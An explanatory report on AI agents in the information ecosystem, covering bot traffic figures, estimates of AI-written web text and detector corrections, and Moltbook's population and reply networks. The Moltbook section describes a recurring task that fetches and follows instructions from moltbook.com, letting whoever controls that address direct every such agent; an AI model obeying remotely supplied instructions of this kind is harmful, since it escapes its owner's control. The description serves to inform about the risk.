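# What happens to information ecosystems when most participants are AI agents

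## What an information ecosystem of AI agents is

An information ecosystem consists of the people, programs, platforms and archives that produce, rank, read and store shared information. The public web is the largest example. For most of its history, people wrote the bulk of what others read there, while programs fetched, sorted and copied it. Programs built on language models can now also write, and they can read, vote on and answer what other programs wrote. On a few platforms, they are supposed to be the only participants.

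The "dead internet theory" has circulated on forums since the 2010s, and critics often dismissed it as a fringe conspiracy theory, as Osmonbekov (2026) recalls in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*. The original theory claimed that most online activity comes from bots and that someone coordinates them to control the public. Osmonbekov calls the first claim a measurable fact, partly because the internet company Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of webpage requests to bots in June 2026. That figure does not support the claim about coordination. It also measures only traffic, and a bot can request a page without writing anything that anyone will later read.

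### Models, agents, bots and owners

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of text, called the training corpus, well. After training, those numbers normally stay fixed. A model by itself cannot access the web or start running on its own, and it stops once it has responded to the text it was given.

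An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can read, post and act online without a person approving each step. The program gives the model a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, such as opening a page or submitting a comment. The model outputs one of these actions, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) describes agents as systems that "couple language with action".

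The model's internal numbers do not change while the loop runs, so whatever an agent carries over from one day to the next is usually text that the program saves and feeds back in. New text in the input can therefore change an agent's behaviour a good deal without any retraining.

The owner is the person or organisation that configures an agent and can change its instructions. A bot is any automated client, and agents are one kind of bot. Most other kinds are simpler:

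- A crawler follows links and saves copies of pages, for a search index or a training corpus. It posts nothing.
- A scripted bot may post, but its programmer fixed the messages or the templates in advance. It might send the same reply to every post that contains a certain word.

An agent, by contrast, can write a new reply to a post its owner did not foresee. Some measurement companies try to count these groups separately. Osmonbekov cites figures from the security firm HUMAN that distinguish agents, which click links and fill in forms, from scrapers, which extract content from pages, and crawlers, which gather training text. The separation is imperfect because a website's operator receives only requests, and an agent using an ordinary browser can be mistaken for a person.

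### The loop from reading to training

An ecosystem in which agents do much of the reading and writing runs in a cycle:

1. Agents read. Posts, pages and search results enter the model's input.
2. Agents write. They publish posts, replies and whole pages that depend partly on what they have just read.
3. A platform ranks. Its software orders the new text, often by votes and age, and so determines what the next reader meets first.
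4. Others react. Agents and people vote, reply, follow and click. These recorded reactions are engagement, and they feed back into the ranking.
5. Archives store the result. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which developers build many training corpora, is the best known.
6. New models train on the stored text, and owners build new agents on those models.

The first four steps can repeat within minutes without changing any model. The last two take months or longer and depend on what archive operators and AI developers choose to keep. A phrase that agents copy from each other can therefore spread within minutes, but it reaches later models only if it also passes through the last two steps.

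Language models trained on human forum posts now write similar posts themselves. *Best Of Moltbook*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay, notes that the discussion site Reddit is among the prime sources of training data, and suggests that this is why language models imitate Reddit users so well. It is less clear whether agents' own forum posts will also become training data. The essay guessed that AI companies would think hard before training on them, but allowed that the material could spread by other routes.

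### Moltbook

People and machines mix on most of the web, and nobody can reliably tell them apart. Researchers have therefore concentrated on Moltbook, a forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026 for AI agents only. Holtz's archive contains one post from 27 January, 44 from 28 January and about 7,400 from 30 January, when the site drew wide attention.

Moltbook grew out of OpenClaw, a free program by Peter Steinberger that turns a language model into a personal assistant. OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, can open files there, and takes instructions through messaging apps. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) described how such an assistant joins Moltbook. The owner sends it a link to a file of instructions, which the agent follows to register through Moltbook's application programming interface (API), a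 set of commands that one program can send to another over the internet. The agent then sends a claim link to its owner, who posts a message on X to prove ownership. A copy of the instructions on skills.cat also includes an email check so the owner can log in later and manage the account.

The instructions also set up a recurring task. Whenever at least four hours have passed since its last visit, the agent fetches another file from moltbook.com and follows it. Willison warned that whoever controls that address can send new instructions to every agent with the task installed, so an agent's owner is not the only person who can direct it.

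An agent on Moltbook can do roughly what a Reddit user can. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) describes how the site works. An agent writes a post in a "submolt", a community devoted to a topic, such as m/gaming. Other agents vote the post up or down and comment on it or on each other's comments, forming a tree of discussion. The feed can rank posts by their vote scores. Agents also follow one another, subscribe to submolts and collect karma, a running tally of approval. The shared design lets researchers compare agents on Moltbook with people on Reddit. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the sites also differ in age, size and the kinds of people who use them or send agents to them.

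Owners vary widely in how much they control what their agents post. De Marzo and colleagues list three influences on an agent's posts: the owner's instructions, context from its earlier interactions, and whatever it comes across while browsing. Astral Codex Ten describes possible instructions ranging from "Post about whatever you want" to a suggested topic to finished text to post word for word. Owners can also influence posts indirectly. One agent whose owner used it for Islamic prayer reminders offered an Islamic perspective in a discussion of what it is like to switch models, apparently without anyone asking for one.

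The essay gives two reasons to think that people did not dictate everything. There were too many comments, arriving too fast, and the essayist's own agent wrote similar ones when told to take part. This seems persuasive for most of the text, but it doesn't show whether a person dictated a particular post, and the essayist warns that any especially interesting one may have started with a human.

Officially, humans may only watch Moltbook. The home page carried the line "Humans welcome to observe", and according to The Decoder's *Moltbook is a human-free Reddit clone where AI agents discuss cybersecurity*, the visual interface is for these observers, while agents use the API. At first, the rule was easy to get around. *Hacking Moltbook*, from the cloud security company Wiz, reported that a person could post as an "agent" with a basic web request, and that the platform could not check whether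 a model had written a post. Moltbook introduced a test to filter out humans in February 2026, but such a test cannot stop an owner from giving an agent a finished text to post.

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was acquiring Moltbook and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr. It did not disclose the financial terms, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The founders were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, on 16 March, after the deal closed. Meta's statement, which appears in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, singled out the idea of connecting agents through "an always-on directory", and not the forum's conversations. Moltbook then rewrote its terms of use, which had held the AI itself responsible for its posts. The new terms, DigitalToday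 reported, hold the agent's owner fully responsible and require the owner to be at least 13.

### Registered accounts and active agents

Published figures for Moltbook's population differ by a factor of a hundred or more, mostly because they count different things. Willison's 30 January screenshot of the home page showed 32,912 agents. The Decoder first reported 35,000, then corrected the figure to 150,000 and later to 1,146,946. When Wiz's researchers looked at the database around the end of the month, the count was 1.5 million.

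The 1.5 million figure counts registered accounts, which belonged to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Wiz found no limit on the rate of sign-ups, so a short script could create accounts by the million. A handful of people with scripts could have created most of the total, so the typical owner probably had fewer than 88. Some duplicates may be accidental. In one popular post, an agent wrote that it had registered a second account after losing its memory of the first.

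Research archives count agents that did something visible. Holtz defines an active agent as one with at least one post or comment, and the API gave details only for those agents. Holtz counted 6,159 active agents in the first three and a half days. De Marzo and colleagues, whose archive runs from 27 January to 6 October 2026, counted 184,909, or about 12% of the registered number. Neither figure includes agents that only read and vote.

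Even 184,909 is a cumulative total. The number of agents active in a given week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell more than tenfold, to below about 12,400. Toward the end of the period the site still gained roughly 10,000 posts a day and several times as many comments, and the archive holds about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. For most research purposes the active count is the right one, because the registered count mainly reflects how easy it was to register.

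### Meta's plan for a network of Muse agents

Meta has a larger ambition for a different product, Muse, which it launched in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. On an earnings call on 21 October, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said he expected Muse to serve billions of people. He argued that "billions of Muses in a network at scale" would get more done by working together, and said Meta wanted to build this network as quickly as possible.

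*Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent. A network of two billion would be about two hundred times as large. Zuckerberg conceded that Muse is already "very compute intensive to run", and Meta is waiving upfront charges for everyone so that more people join.

Yildirim notes that it remains unclear what the agents would do with each other. Their effect on the information ecosystem depends heavily on this. Shopping is the most common use so far. If two agents settle a purchase in private, they leave no public text that could enter a public archive or a training corpus built from one. Agents that publish reviews, answers or recommendations for other agents to read would contribute to every step of the cycle, at a scale far beyond Moltbook's. For now the network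 is a stated intention, and nobody has measurements of it.

### Four measures

Studies of these systems lean on a few quantities.

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. "The cat slept" and "A kitten napped" should have vectors that are close together, and the vector for "Interest rates rose" should be far from both.

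Cosine distance measures how far two vectors differ in direction. It equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, or 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|). Vectors pointing the same way have distance 0, and vectors at right angles have distance 1. The distance between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, so they point in nearly the same direction. Researchers often average this distance over many pairs of posts to estimate how varied the posts are. The distance is only a proxy for difference in meaning, since an embedding model may place a sentence and its negation close together.

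The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when every participant has the same amount to nearly 1 when one participant has everything. It is 0.75 if one of four agents writes all the posts, and 0.999 if one of a thousand does. Holtz obtained 0.839 for posts and comments per active agent in Moltbook's first days. The coefficient depends heavily on who is counted. If the same inequality held among the active 12% of accounts, counting the silent 88% as zeros would raise it to about 0.98.

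Reciprocity is the share of directed links in a network that are matched by a link in the opposite direction. If A replies to B, B replies to A, and A replies to C, two of the three links are matched, so reciprocity is 2/3. Holtz's reply network had 70,145 directed links between 63,246 pairs of agents, so 6,899 pairs had links both ways, and their 13,798 links make up 0.197 of the total. The measure counts one reply in return the same as a hundred. A short archive also cuts off replies that would have come later, so a low value over a few days is weaker evidence of one-sidedness than the same value over several months.

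## How much of the web's traffic and text comes from machines

Bots now make most of the requests for web pages, at least on the sites that the largest measurement companies can observe. Most of these bots are crawlers and older kinds of automation, and very few are agents. The best estimate is that about a quarter of the pages in Common Crawl contain text that a language model wrote or edited. Among newly published English articles, the share is closer to half.

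### Requests for web pages

A browser opens a web page by making many requests, first for the page itself, which is an HTML file, and then for its images, scripts and fonts. Cloudflare handles these requests for millions of websites, and its 57.5% figure for June 2026 covers only requests for HTML files.

People still account for well over half of all requests. heise online's *Bots übernehmen Internet früher als gedacht* reports Cloudflare figures of 66% for humans and 34% for bots. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which uses the same Cloudflare data, puts bots at 35.5% for July to September 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier. Bots can make up a larger share of HTML requests than of all requests because a bot collecting text can fetch the HTML and skip the rest. The June figures for HTML and for all requests are consistent if visitors that Cloudflare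 classes as human make about 2.6 times as many requests per page as bots do. The HTML share is probably the better measure for an information ecosystem, since HTML contains most of the text.

Cloudflare can only estimate whether a request comes from a person or a machine. Its *Glossary* describes a score from 1 to 99, where 1 to 29 means "likely automated" and 30 to 99 means "likely human", so an agent that scores 30 is counted as a person. Detection systems also mistake people for machines. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which they wrongly flagged 7% to 15% of real traffic.

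Chief executive Matthew Prince announced the June crossover as something new, but Cloudflare's earlier figures suggest that bots were already ahead. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* divided HTML requests among people, AI bots, other bots and Googlebot, which Google uses both for its search index and for AI training. The averages for 2025, which appear in PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*, were:

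- people, 43.5%
- bots unrelated to AI, 47.9%
- Googlebot, 4.5%
- AI bots, 4.2%

Bots made about 56.5% of page requests in 2025, nearly the same share as in June 2026. The balance also moves by several points within a year. For example, Search Engine Journal reported a human share of 47% for 2 December 2025. The exact date when bots overtook humans therefore matters little.

The small share of AI bots matters more here than the total for all bots. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, company engineer Rynne Whitnah says that bots such as scrapers and search indexers have long outnumbered people. Whitnah's colleague Sandi Besen points out that a research agent may run 20 searches to answer one person's question. Requests are also a poor measure of attention. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* notes that people still account for most of the time spent watching, scrolling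 and posting.

Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts bots at 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% in 2024. Imperva, a security company owned by the French group Thales, does not say in its announcement what unit of traffic it counts, so the 53% cannot be matched to either of Cloudflare's counts. The report focuses on malicious bots, which it puts at 40% of all traffic, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*. That would be about three-quarters of bot traffic.

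Cloudflare, Imperva and HUMAN Security all sell defences against bots, so they gain when customers believe that bots are everywhere. That is a reason to check how they define their terms, though it doesn't make their numbers wrong. Websites with bot problems are also more likely to buy these products and so to appear in the data, and no company can observe the whole web.

### Agents within AI traffic

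The most detailed breakdown comes from HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), which covers more than a quadrillion interactions with its customers' sites during 2025. Automated traffic grew by 23.5% that year and human traffic by 3.1%. Within the automated part, HUMAN separates out "AI-driven" traffic, which AI systems generate or which someone generates on their behalf, and sorts it into three types:

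| Type | What it does | January 2025 | December 2025 | Whole year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training crawlers | Collect text in bulk for training models | about 90% | 74% | 67.5% |
| AI scrapers | Fetch current information to answer a user's question | about 10% | 24% | 31.9% |
| Agents and agentic browsers | Navigate pages, fill in forms, buy things | close to 0 | 1.7% | about 0.6% |

The crawlers' share for the whole year is lower than in either January or December because scrapers took a larger share in the months between. Akamai (2026), another network company, also found that training crawlers were the largest category of AI bot on its network.

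Agent traffic grew by 7,851% over the year, or about eightyfold, from what HUMAN calls a very low base. If AI bots made 4.2% of page requests, as on Cloudflare's network, and agents accounted for 1.7% of those, then agents made roughly 0.07% of all page requests, or one in 1,400. This estimate combines two companies' data and leaves out agents that passed for people, so the true share may be several times higher. The estimate is for 2025, and another eightyfold increase in a year would bring it to nearly 6%.

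Most of the agents HUMAN observed were shopping. Product and search pages received 77% of their traffic, checkout pages 2.3%, and pages that HUMAN labels "content" 3.6%. These shares partly reflect which sites HUMAN protects. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* puts HUMAN's customer base at around 1,200, and more than 95% of the AI-driven traffic went to retail, media and travel. HUMAN also identifies bots partly by their self-reported names, and its researchers found that many requests under the names ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity came from other sources.

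### Detecting text that a model wrote

Request logs do not record who wrote a page, and most pages do not include that information either. Researchers therefore use detectors, which are programs that estimate from the text alone whether a language model was involved in writing it.

Some AI-text detectors, such as Open Pangram, a free detector from the company Pangram Labs, are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. Another detector, Binoculars, needs no labelled examples. It measures how well language models predict a text, since text from a model tends to be easier for other models to predict. It then compares this with how well one model predicts another's guesses, so that an unusual topic alone does not make a text look human.

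Both approaches make two kinds of error. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it leaves alone. Let p be the true share of AI pages. The detector flags some of them correctly and some human pages by mistake:

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the standard correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

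true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.99 flags 10% of pages as AI text. The true share of AI pages is (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.79, or about 11.4%. To check this, take 1,000 pages, of which 114 are AI text. The detector flags about 91 of those and about 9 of the 886 human pages, for a total of 100.

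The correction can be much larger, and it can raise or lower the estimate. If sensitivity is 0.363, the same 10% implies a true share of 25.5%. If sensitivity is 0.72 but the detector wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages, the true share is 8.1%. Both cases are realistic, because researchers measured all three of these rates for Open Pangram under different conditions. The percentage of flagged pages is therefore hard to interpret on its own.

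### A quarter of the pages in Common Crawl

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, built a more elaborate version of this correction and applied it to 5.1 million pages. They drew 20,000 domains from each of the 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026, then picked pages at random within each domain. A page was eligible if software could extract at least 500 characters of main text from it (about 80 English words), and 58% of all captures passed. They counted a page as AI text if a model had generated or edited it, so the total includes articles that a person wrote and a model polished.

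By this definition, 23.6% of eligible pages contained AI text in August 2026. The 95% credible interval was 22.9% to 24.4%, meaning that under the model there is a 95% probability that the true share is in this range. The share rose by 0.2 percentage points a year up to February 2023, by 4.6 a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 a year since.

AI text has spread unevenly and is more common on less prominent domains. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score that depends on how many other domains link to a domain and how well linked those are. The top 0.001% of domains, among them WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, had AI text on 11.6% of their pages, compared with 27.5% for the lowest-ranked 90%. The lower group includes small businesses and personal sites, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder. The bottom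 two of the study's six tiers hold 70.5% of eligible pages and account for 78.8% of the increase in AI text since December 2021. Adjusting for language, page length and type of domain barely changed the gap between the top and bottom groups.

A reader who follows links will therefore see less AI text than the overall figure suggests. Averaged over the whole period, the top tier holds about 4% of eligible pages but 30% of the PageRank, which approximates the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend there. A training corpus that includes every page once contains AI text at the overall rate.

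The share was also much higher for pages only in English (32.8%) than for pages with no English (17.0%) or with English and another language (20.2%). It was 29.5% on .com domains, 14.6% on .org, and about 6% on .edu and .gov. Pages of 300 words or more had about twice the share of pages under 150 words, although this comparison assumes that the detectors are equally sensitive at every length.

### How much depends on the detector

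To measure false alarms, Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on 30 crawls from before January 2022, when there was very little AI text, so they treated nearly every flag as an error. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages in those crawls, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. They also ran Pangram Labs' newer commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged. This seems like good evidence that the open version's flags on these pages were mistakes.

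Missed AI text is harder to measure because nobody has a large set of web pages whose authorship is known, so the team used labelled test collections. Open Pangram caught 72% of the fully AI-generated texts in one English collection and only 36.3% of those in other languages. The non-English texts came from models from around 2023 and covered only some of the languages on the web, so the 17.0% estimate for pages without English is among the less reliable in the study. It ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% depending on the team's assumptions.

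Binoculars was meant to provide an independent check on pages containing English. It caught between 36% and 73% of AI texts in the test collections, but did hardly better than chance on real web pages. In the most recent crawls, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram. Pangram Labs gave the project free research credits but, according to the paper, had no say in the research.

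The overall figure changed little under most changes to the statistical model. It stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% in every full-data version that allowed the detectors' error rates to change once after 2021 and let prevalence vary over time. It was 27.7% when the error rates could not change at all, but that version fitted the data much worse. The estimate was less stable in a small pilot that let the error rates drift continuously, where the final level ranged from 9% to 22% depending on how much drift the team allowed. A rise in flags can mean more AI text or more false alarms, and there is no set of pages from after 2022 known to be human-written that could be used to tell the two apart. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% assumes a single change in error rates, so the true uncertainty is considerably wider. The rise itself and the gap between well-linked and poorly linked sites still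 seem well supported.

### Why other studies give 10%, 35% or 50%

Three other studies measured AI text on the web and reached quite different numbers.

For the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the AI-text detector Open Pangram on a random sample of 10,000 English pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026. It flagged 10% of the whole sample and over one-third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

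*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* is a study by Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies get traffic from search engines. Graphite ran 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl through three commercial AI detectors, averaged the results, and found that 49.9% of those published in the first quarter of 2026 were primarily AI-generated. The share had reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

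Dolezal, Alam and colleagues studied newly archived English pages from the Internet Archive in *The impact of AI-generated text on the internet* (2026). About 35% were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, according to Visokay and colleagues' summary of the study. The sample had one page per website, so the figure is roughly a share of new sites.

| Study | What it counts | Language | Date | AI share |
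| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Archived pages of any age | English | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Archived pages of any age, 500 characters or more | All | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English-only pages | English | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages published since ChatGPT | English | July 2026 | over one-third |
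| Dolezal and colleagues | New pages, one per website | English | mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New articles | English | early 2026 | 49.9% |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the age of the pages. Many pages in an archive date from before 2022, when hardly any AI text was online. The two Pew figures use the same detector and the same sample, and they differ more than threefold because of page age alone.

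The share of AI text also depends on the type of page. Graphite kept only pages whose code labels them as articles for search engines. Publishers who add the label probably care about search traffic, and cheap AI articles are one way to pursue it. Graphite's results are therefore weak evidence about shop listings, documentation or personal home pages. Among articles, the share also varies with the kind of publisher. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025, in which Russell and colleagues detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets.

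Pew's figure for AI text is 10% of English pages, while Visokay and colleagues' is 32.8%. Age and type of page do not explain the gap, because both teams drew on pages of any age in the same archive, a month apart. Both also used Open Pangram, but they cannot have used it in the same way, because it flagged about 1% of pages in Pew's samples from 2021 and 4.5% of English-only pages in the other team's early crawls. Pew's stricter use produces fewer false alarms and presumably misses more AI text. Assuming a specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.72, Pew's 10% corrects to 12.7%. With the same specificity, the sensitivity would have to be about 0.28 for the corrected figure to reach 32.8%.

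The 500-character minimum accounts for some of the remaining gap. Visokay and colleagues calculate that the detector would have flagged 13% to 19% if they had counted all English captures without extracting the main text. That range is entirely above Pew's 10%, although they describe it as bracketing that figure. Part of the disagreement remains unexplained, and estimates from about 13% to 33% seem defensible for English pages.

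Pew also has evidence that doesn't depend on a detector. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes are about twice as frequent as in 2023, and the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction has nearly tripled. People may be picking up these habits from models, so the counts can't be used to calculate the share of pages written by AI. But they make it unlikely that the rise is an artefact of one company's detection software.

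### A flat share of new articles and a rising total

Graphite reports a plateau since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues report that growth nearly doubled at about the same time. Both can be true. Suppose that each year new pages replace a fraction r of the archive at random. Then

yearly change in the total share = r × (AI share of new pages − AI share of the archive)

Suppose r = 0.25, so that the archive's AI share rises each year by a quarter of the gap between it and the AI share of new articles. In 2023 and 2024 the AI share averaged perhaps 30% for new articles and about 6% for the archive. That gap of 24 points would raise the archive's share by 6 points a year. Since early 2025 the averages have been about 50% and 17%, and the gap of 33 points would raise it by about 8 points a year. The archive's AI share rises faster even though the AI share of new articles has stopped growing.

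If the plateau lasts, growth in the total should slow as it approaches 50%, and the total should not exceed that. Graphite guesses that publishers held back because AI articles do badly in search, and it cites its own finding that such articles largely fail to appear in Google and ChatGPT. That incentive could change, so the plateau may not last. Better models could also escape detection more often, which would look like a plateau in the data. Graphite found that its detectors missed fewer than 5% of test articles from three models of 2025 and 2026, but those articles were unedited output from a single prompt.

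### Where agents are the majority

The figures for text include all AI-generated text, whether an agent published it or a person pasted a chatbot's answer into a blog. The share of web text that agents published on their own is unknown, but it must be smaller than the share of AI text.

Moltbook is designed to have a majority of agents, though their owners can dictate posts. Agents are also the majority on some technical services. According to Osmonbekov, the payments company Stripe reported that agents issue 70% of the commands it receives to access data through its API. At Alpaca, a brokerage that customers use through an API, agents' share of calls rose from single digits to 30% between late 2025 and early 2026.

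Bots make most page requests on the open web, and agents are a tiny minority of those bots. Most archived pages show no sign of AI text, and the share of AI text is lowest on government, university and other well-linked sites. New English articles are the only large category of text where models now write about as many as people do.

There is no comparable estimate for the big social platforms. Common Crawl cannot reach many of them, and detectors are unreliable on text as short as a typical post or comment. These platforms are the part of the wider web most like Moltbook. Agents could reply to each other and vote on them in large numbers, and the methods that work for web pages can't measure how many already do.

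## How attention and replies are distributed when agents are the users

On Moltbook, as on Reddit, a few posts collect most of the comments and votes, and interest in a post fades quickly. The clearest difference is that agents rarely answer each other. They tend to comment once under a post and move on, and the post's author seldom comes back. The way agents read the site could produce much of this, although spam, short-lived accounts and mismatched definitions exaggerate it in several studies.

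### A few posts get most of the attention

The number of comments per post on Moltbook is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are far more common than under a bell curve. In the eight-month archive of De Marzo and colleagues, large discussions roughly follow a power law. The share of posts with more than n comments falls in proportion to 1/n^(α−1), where α is 2.22 for posts with at least 100 comments. Raising n tenfold therefore makes such posts about 17 times as rare. Earlier estimates of α for Reddit are 1.7 to 1.9, which would make them only 5 to 8 times as rare, so huge discussions are somewhat scarcer on Moltbook. A lognormal curve, which eventually falls off faster, fits the full eight months better than a power law does.

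Posts also lose attention much as they do on human platforms. De Marzo and colleagues measured the percentage by which a post's comment count grows in each half hour. This growth falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the post's age, though the fitted decline is slightly steeper. A ten-hour-old post therefore grows at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Posts from seven months gave nearly the same curve, so the decline is not just an effect of the launch. Researchers had already found the same 1/t pattern on Twitter.

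Upvotes are even more concentrated. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,040 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days. The Gini coefficient was 0.601 for posts written per account and 0.992 for upvotes received. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of all upvotes. The upvote coefficient fell to 0.837 without the 16 most upvoted accounts and to 0.786 without the top 151. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding by Wang and colleagues that the top 10% of posts had 96.64% of the upvotes.

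The 0.992 probably overstates the inequality. One post in that dataset had 886,840 upvotes, nearly five times the number of agents that posted or commented on Moltbook in its first eight months. Silent accounts or scripts that voted repeatedly must have supplied most of them. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts collected from 27 January to 9 March, which includes the same 12 days, but its most upvoted post had only 7,858 upvotes. Moltbook may have corrected the inflated counts or removed the posts in the meantime.

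*Form Without Function*, from the University of Passau, gives two values for the Gini coefficient of upvotes per agent, 0.901 and 0.931. Posting was also more unequal over longer periods. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) reports a Gini of 0.746 for posts per agent over 61 days. Attention is still more unequal than posting, but by much less than data from the first 12 days suggest.

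### More comments bring fewer extra upvotes

A post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but about six times as many on Moltbook, where De Marzo and colleagues found that average upvotes grow as (number of comments)^0.79.

They tested four possible reasons:

- Large discussions might attract more downvotes. Downvotes are only 0.31% of the 13.5 million votes, so subtracting them changes almost nothing.
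- Votes might stop early while comments continue. The exponent stays below 1 for posts of every age.
- Votes might depend on the author's standing. The exponent stays below 1 for authors with low, middling and high karma.
- Arguments might attract replies without approval. Controlling for contentious content did not remove the gap.

The exponent was between 0.755 and 0.873 in every subset of the data.

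Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that agents comment more than they vote because their recurring instructions included a step for commenting but, until March, none for upvoting. This could explain why 97.3% of comments in their data had no upvotes. It does not explain the exponent, whose cause remains unknown, because a general reluctance to vote would lower the number of upvotes by the same proportion in small and large discussions.

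### Returned links

The studies report reciprocity between 1% and 20%, partly because they define a link differently.

| Study | Period in 2026 | What makes a link from A to B | Reciprocity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | A comments on B's post | 1.0% |
| Ayan | 27 January to 29 March | A comments on B's post | 2.7% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | A directs a comment at B | 3.3% |
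| Holtz | 27 to 31 January | A comments on B's post or replies to B's comment | 19.7% |

When A comments on B's post and B replies to that comment, Holtz counts the reply as a returned link, but Price and colleagues and Ayan do not, because B has not commented on any post by A. About 7,500 comments in Holtz's archive received a reply. If post authors wrote most of those replies, the replies could account for nearly all of the 6,899 pairs with links in both directions.

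The human figures are no more uniform. The often-quoted 22% for Twitter is the share of follow relationships that are mutual, not how often people reply to comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 30% to 60% for online communities, and Holtz cites 30% to 70%. The low figures for Moltbook mean that an agent rarely visits the posts of those who visited its own, and they cannot be compared directly with any of these human figures.

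Few agents return to the discussions under their own posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 8.6% of authors whose posts received comments ever commented there themselves, compared with 30% to 40% on Reddit. Their crawl missed some nested comments, so the true share is probably higher, but the gap is large.

The agents that comment widely are also mostly not the ones that receive many comments. Price and colleagues scored agents as "hubs", which comment on many prominent authors, and "authorities", which receive comments from active hubs. No agent ranked in the top 20 on both scores. Senator_Tommy, for example, received comments from 288 agents and commented on 12. Some agents did both, such as eudaemon_0, which received comments from 423 agents and commented on 401.

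### Links among three agents

In human social networks, two people who know the same third person often know each other, forming a closed triangle. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, looked for such triangles among 17,417 agents on 2 February. They compared the network with random versions that kept each agent's numbers of incoming and outgoing links but changed its partners. Nearly every pattern connecting three agents, including closed triangles, was rarer in the real network.

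The same study found that the clustering coefficient, the share of two-step chains whose ends are linked, was higher on Moltbook than in the randomly rewired versions and nearly all the human networks. This is hard to reconcile with the scarcity of triangles. Rewiring keeps each agent's number of links, so it should barely change the number of two-step chains, and a higher coefficient should then mean more triangles. Hou and Ji counted the patterns in a random sample of 5,000 agents, which may have left out important hubs. The scarcity of triangles is therefore one of the less secure findings about Moltbook.

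*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison with people by matching six months of Moltbook with six months of Reddit starting in January 2008, when Reddit had just let users create their own communities. Moltbook had a larger share of one pattern, in which an agent comments on two others who have no links with each other. Reddit had larger shares of chains and of patterns with mutual replies.

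A few prolific commenters could create much of that difference. An account that comments on k authors produces up to k(k − 1)/2 of these one-to-two patterns. The busiest commenter in Price and colleagues' network commented on 3,473 authors, enough to produce about 6 million patterns. The result describes the network as a whole and may not describe how a typical agent behaves.

### Shallow threads and comments that do not argue

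Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 85.6% of Moltbook posts with comments have no replies to those comments. Many of these discussions are small, with a median of two commenters, so there was little to reply to.

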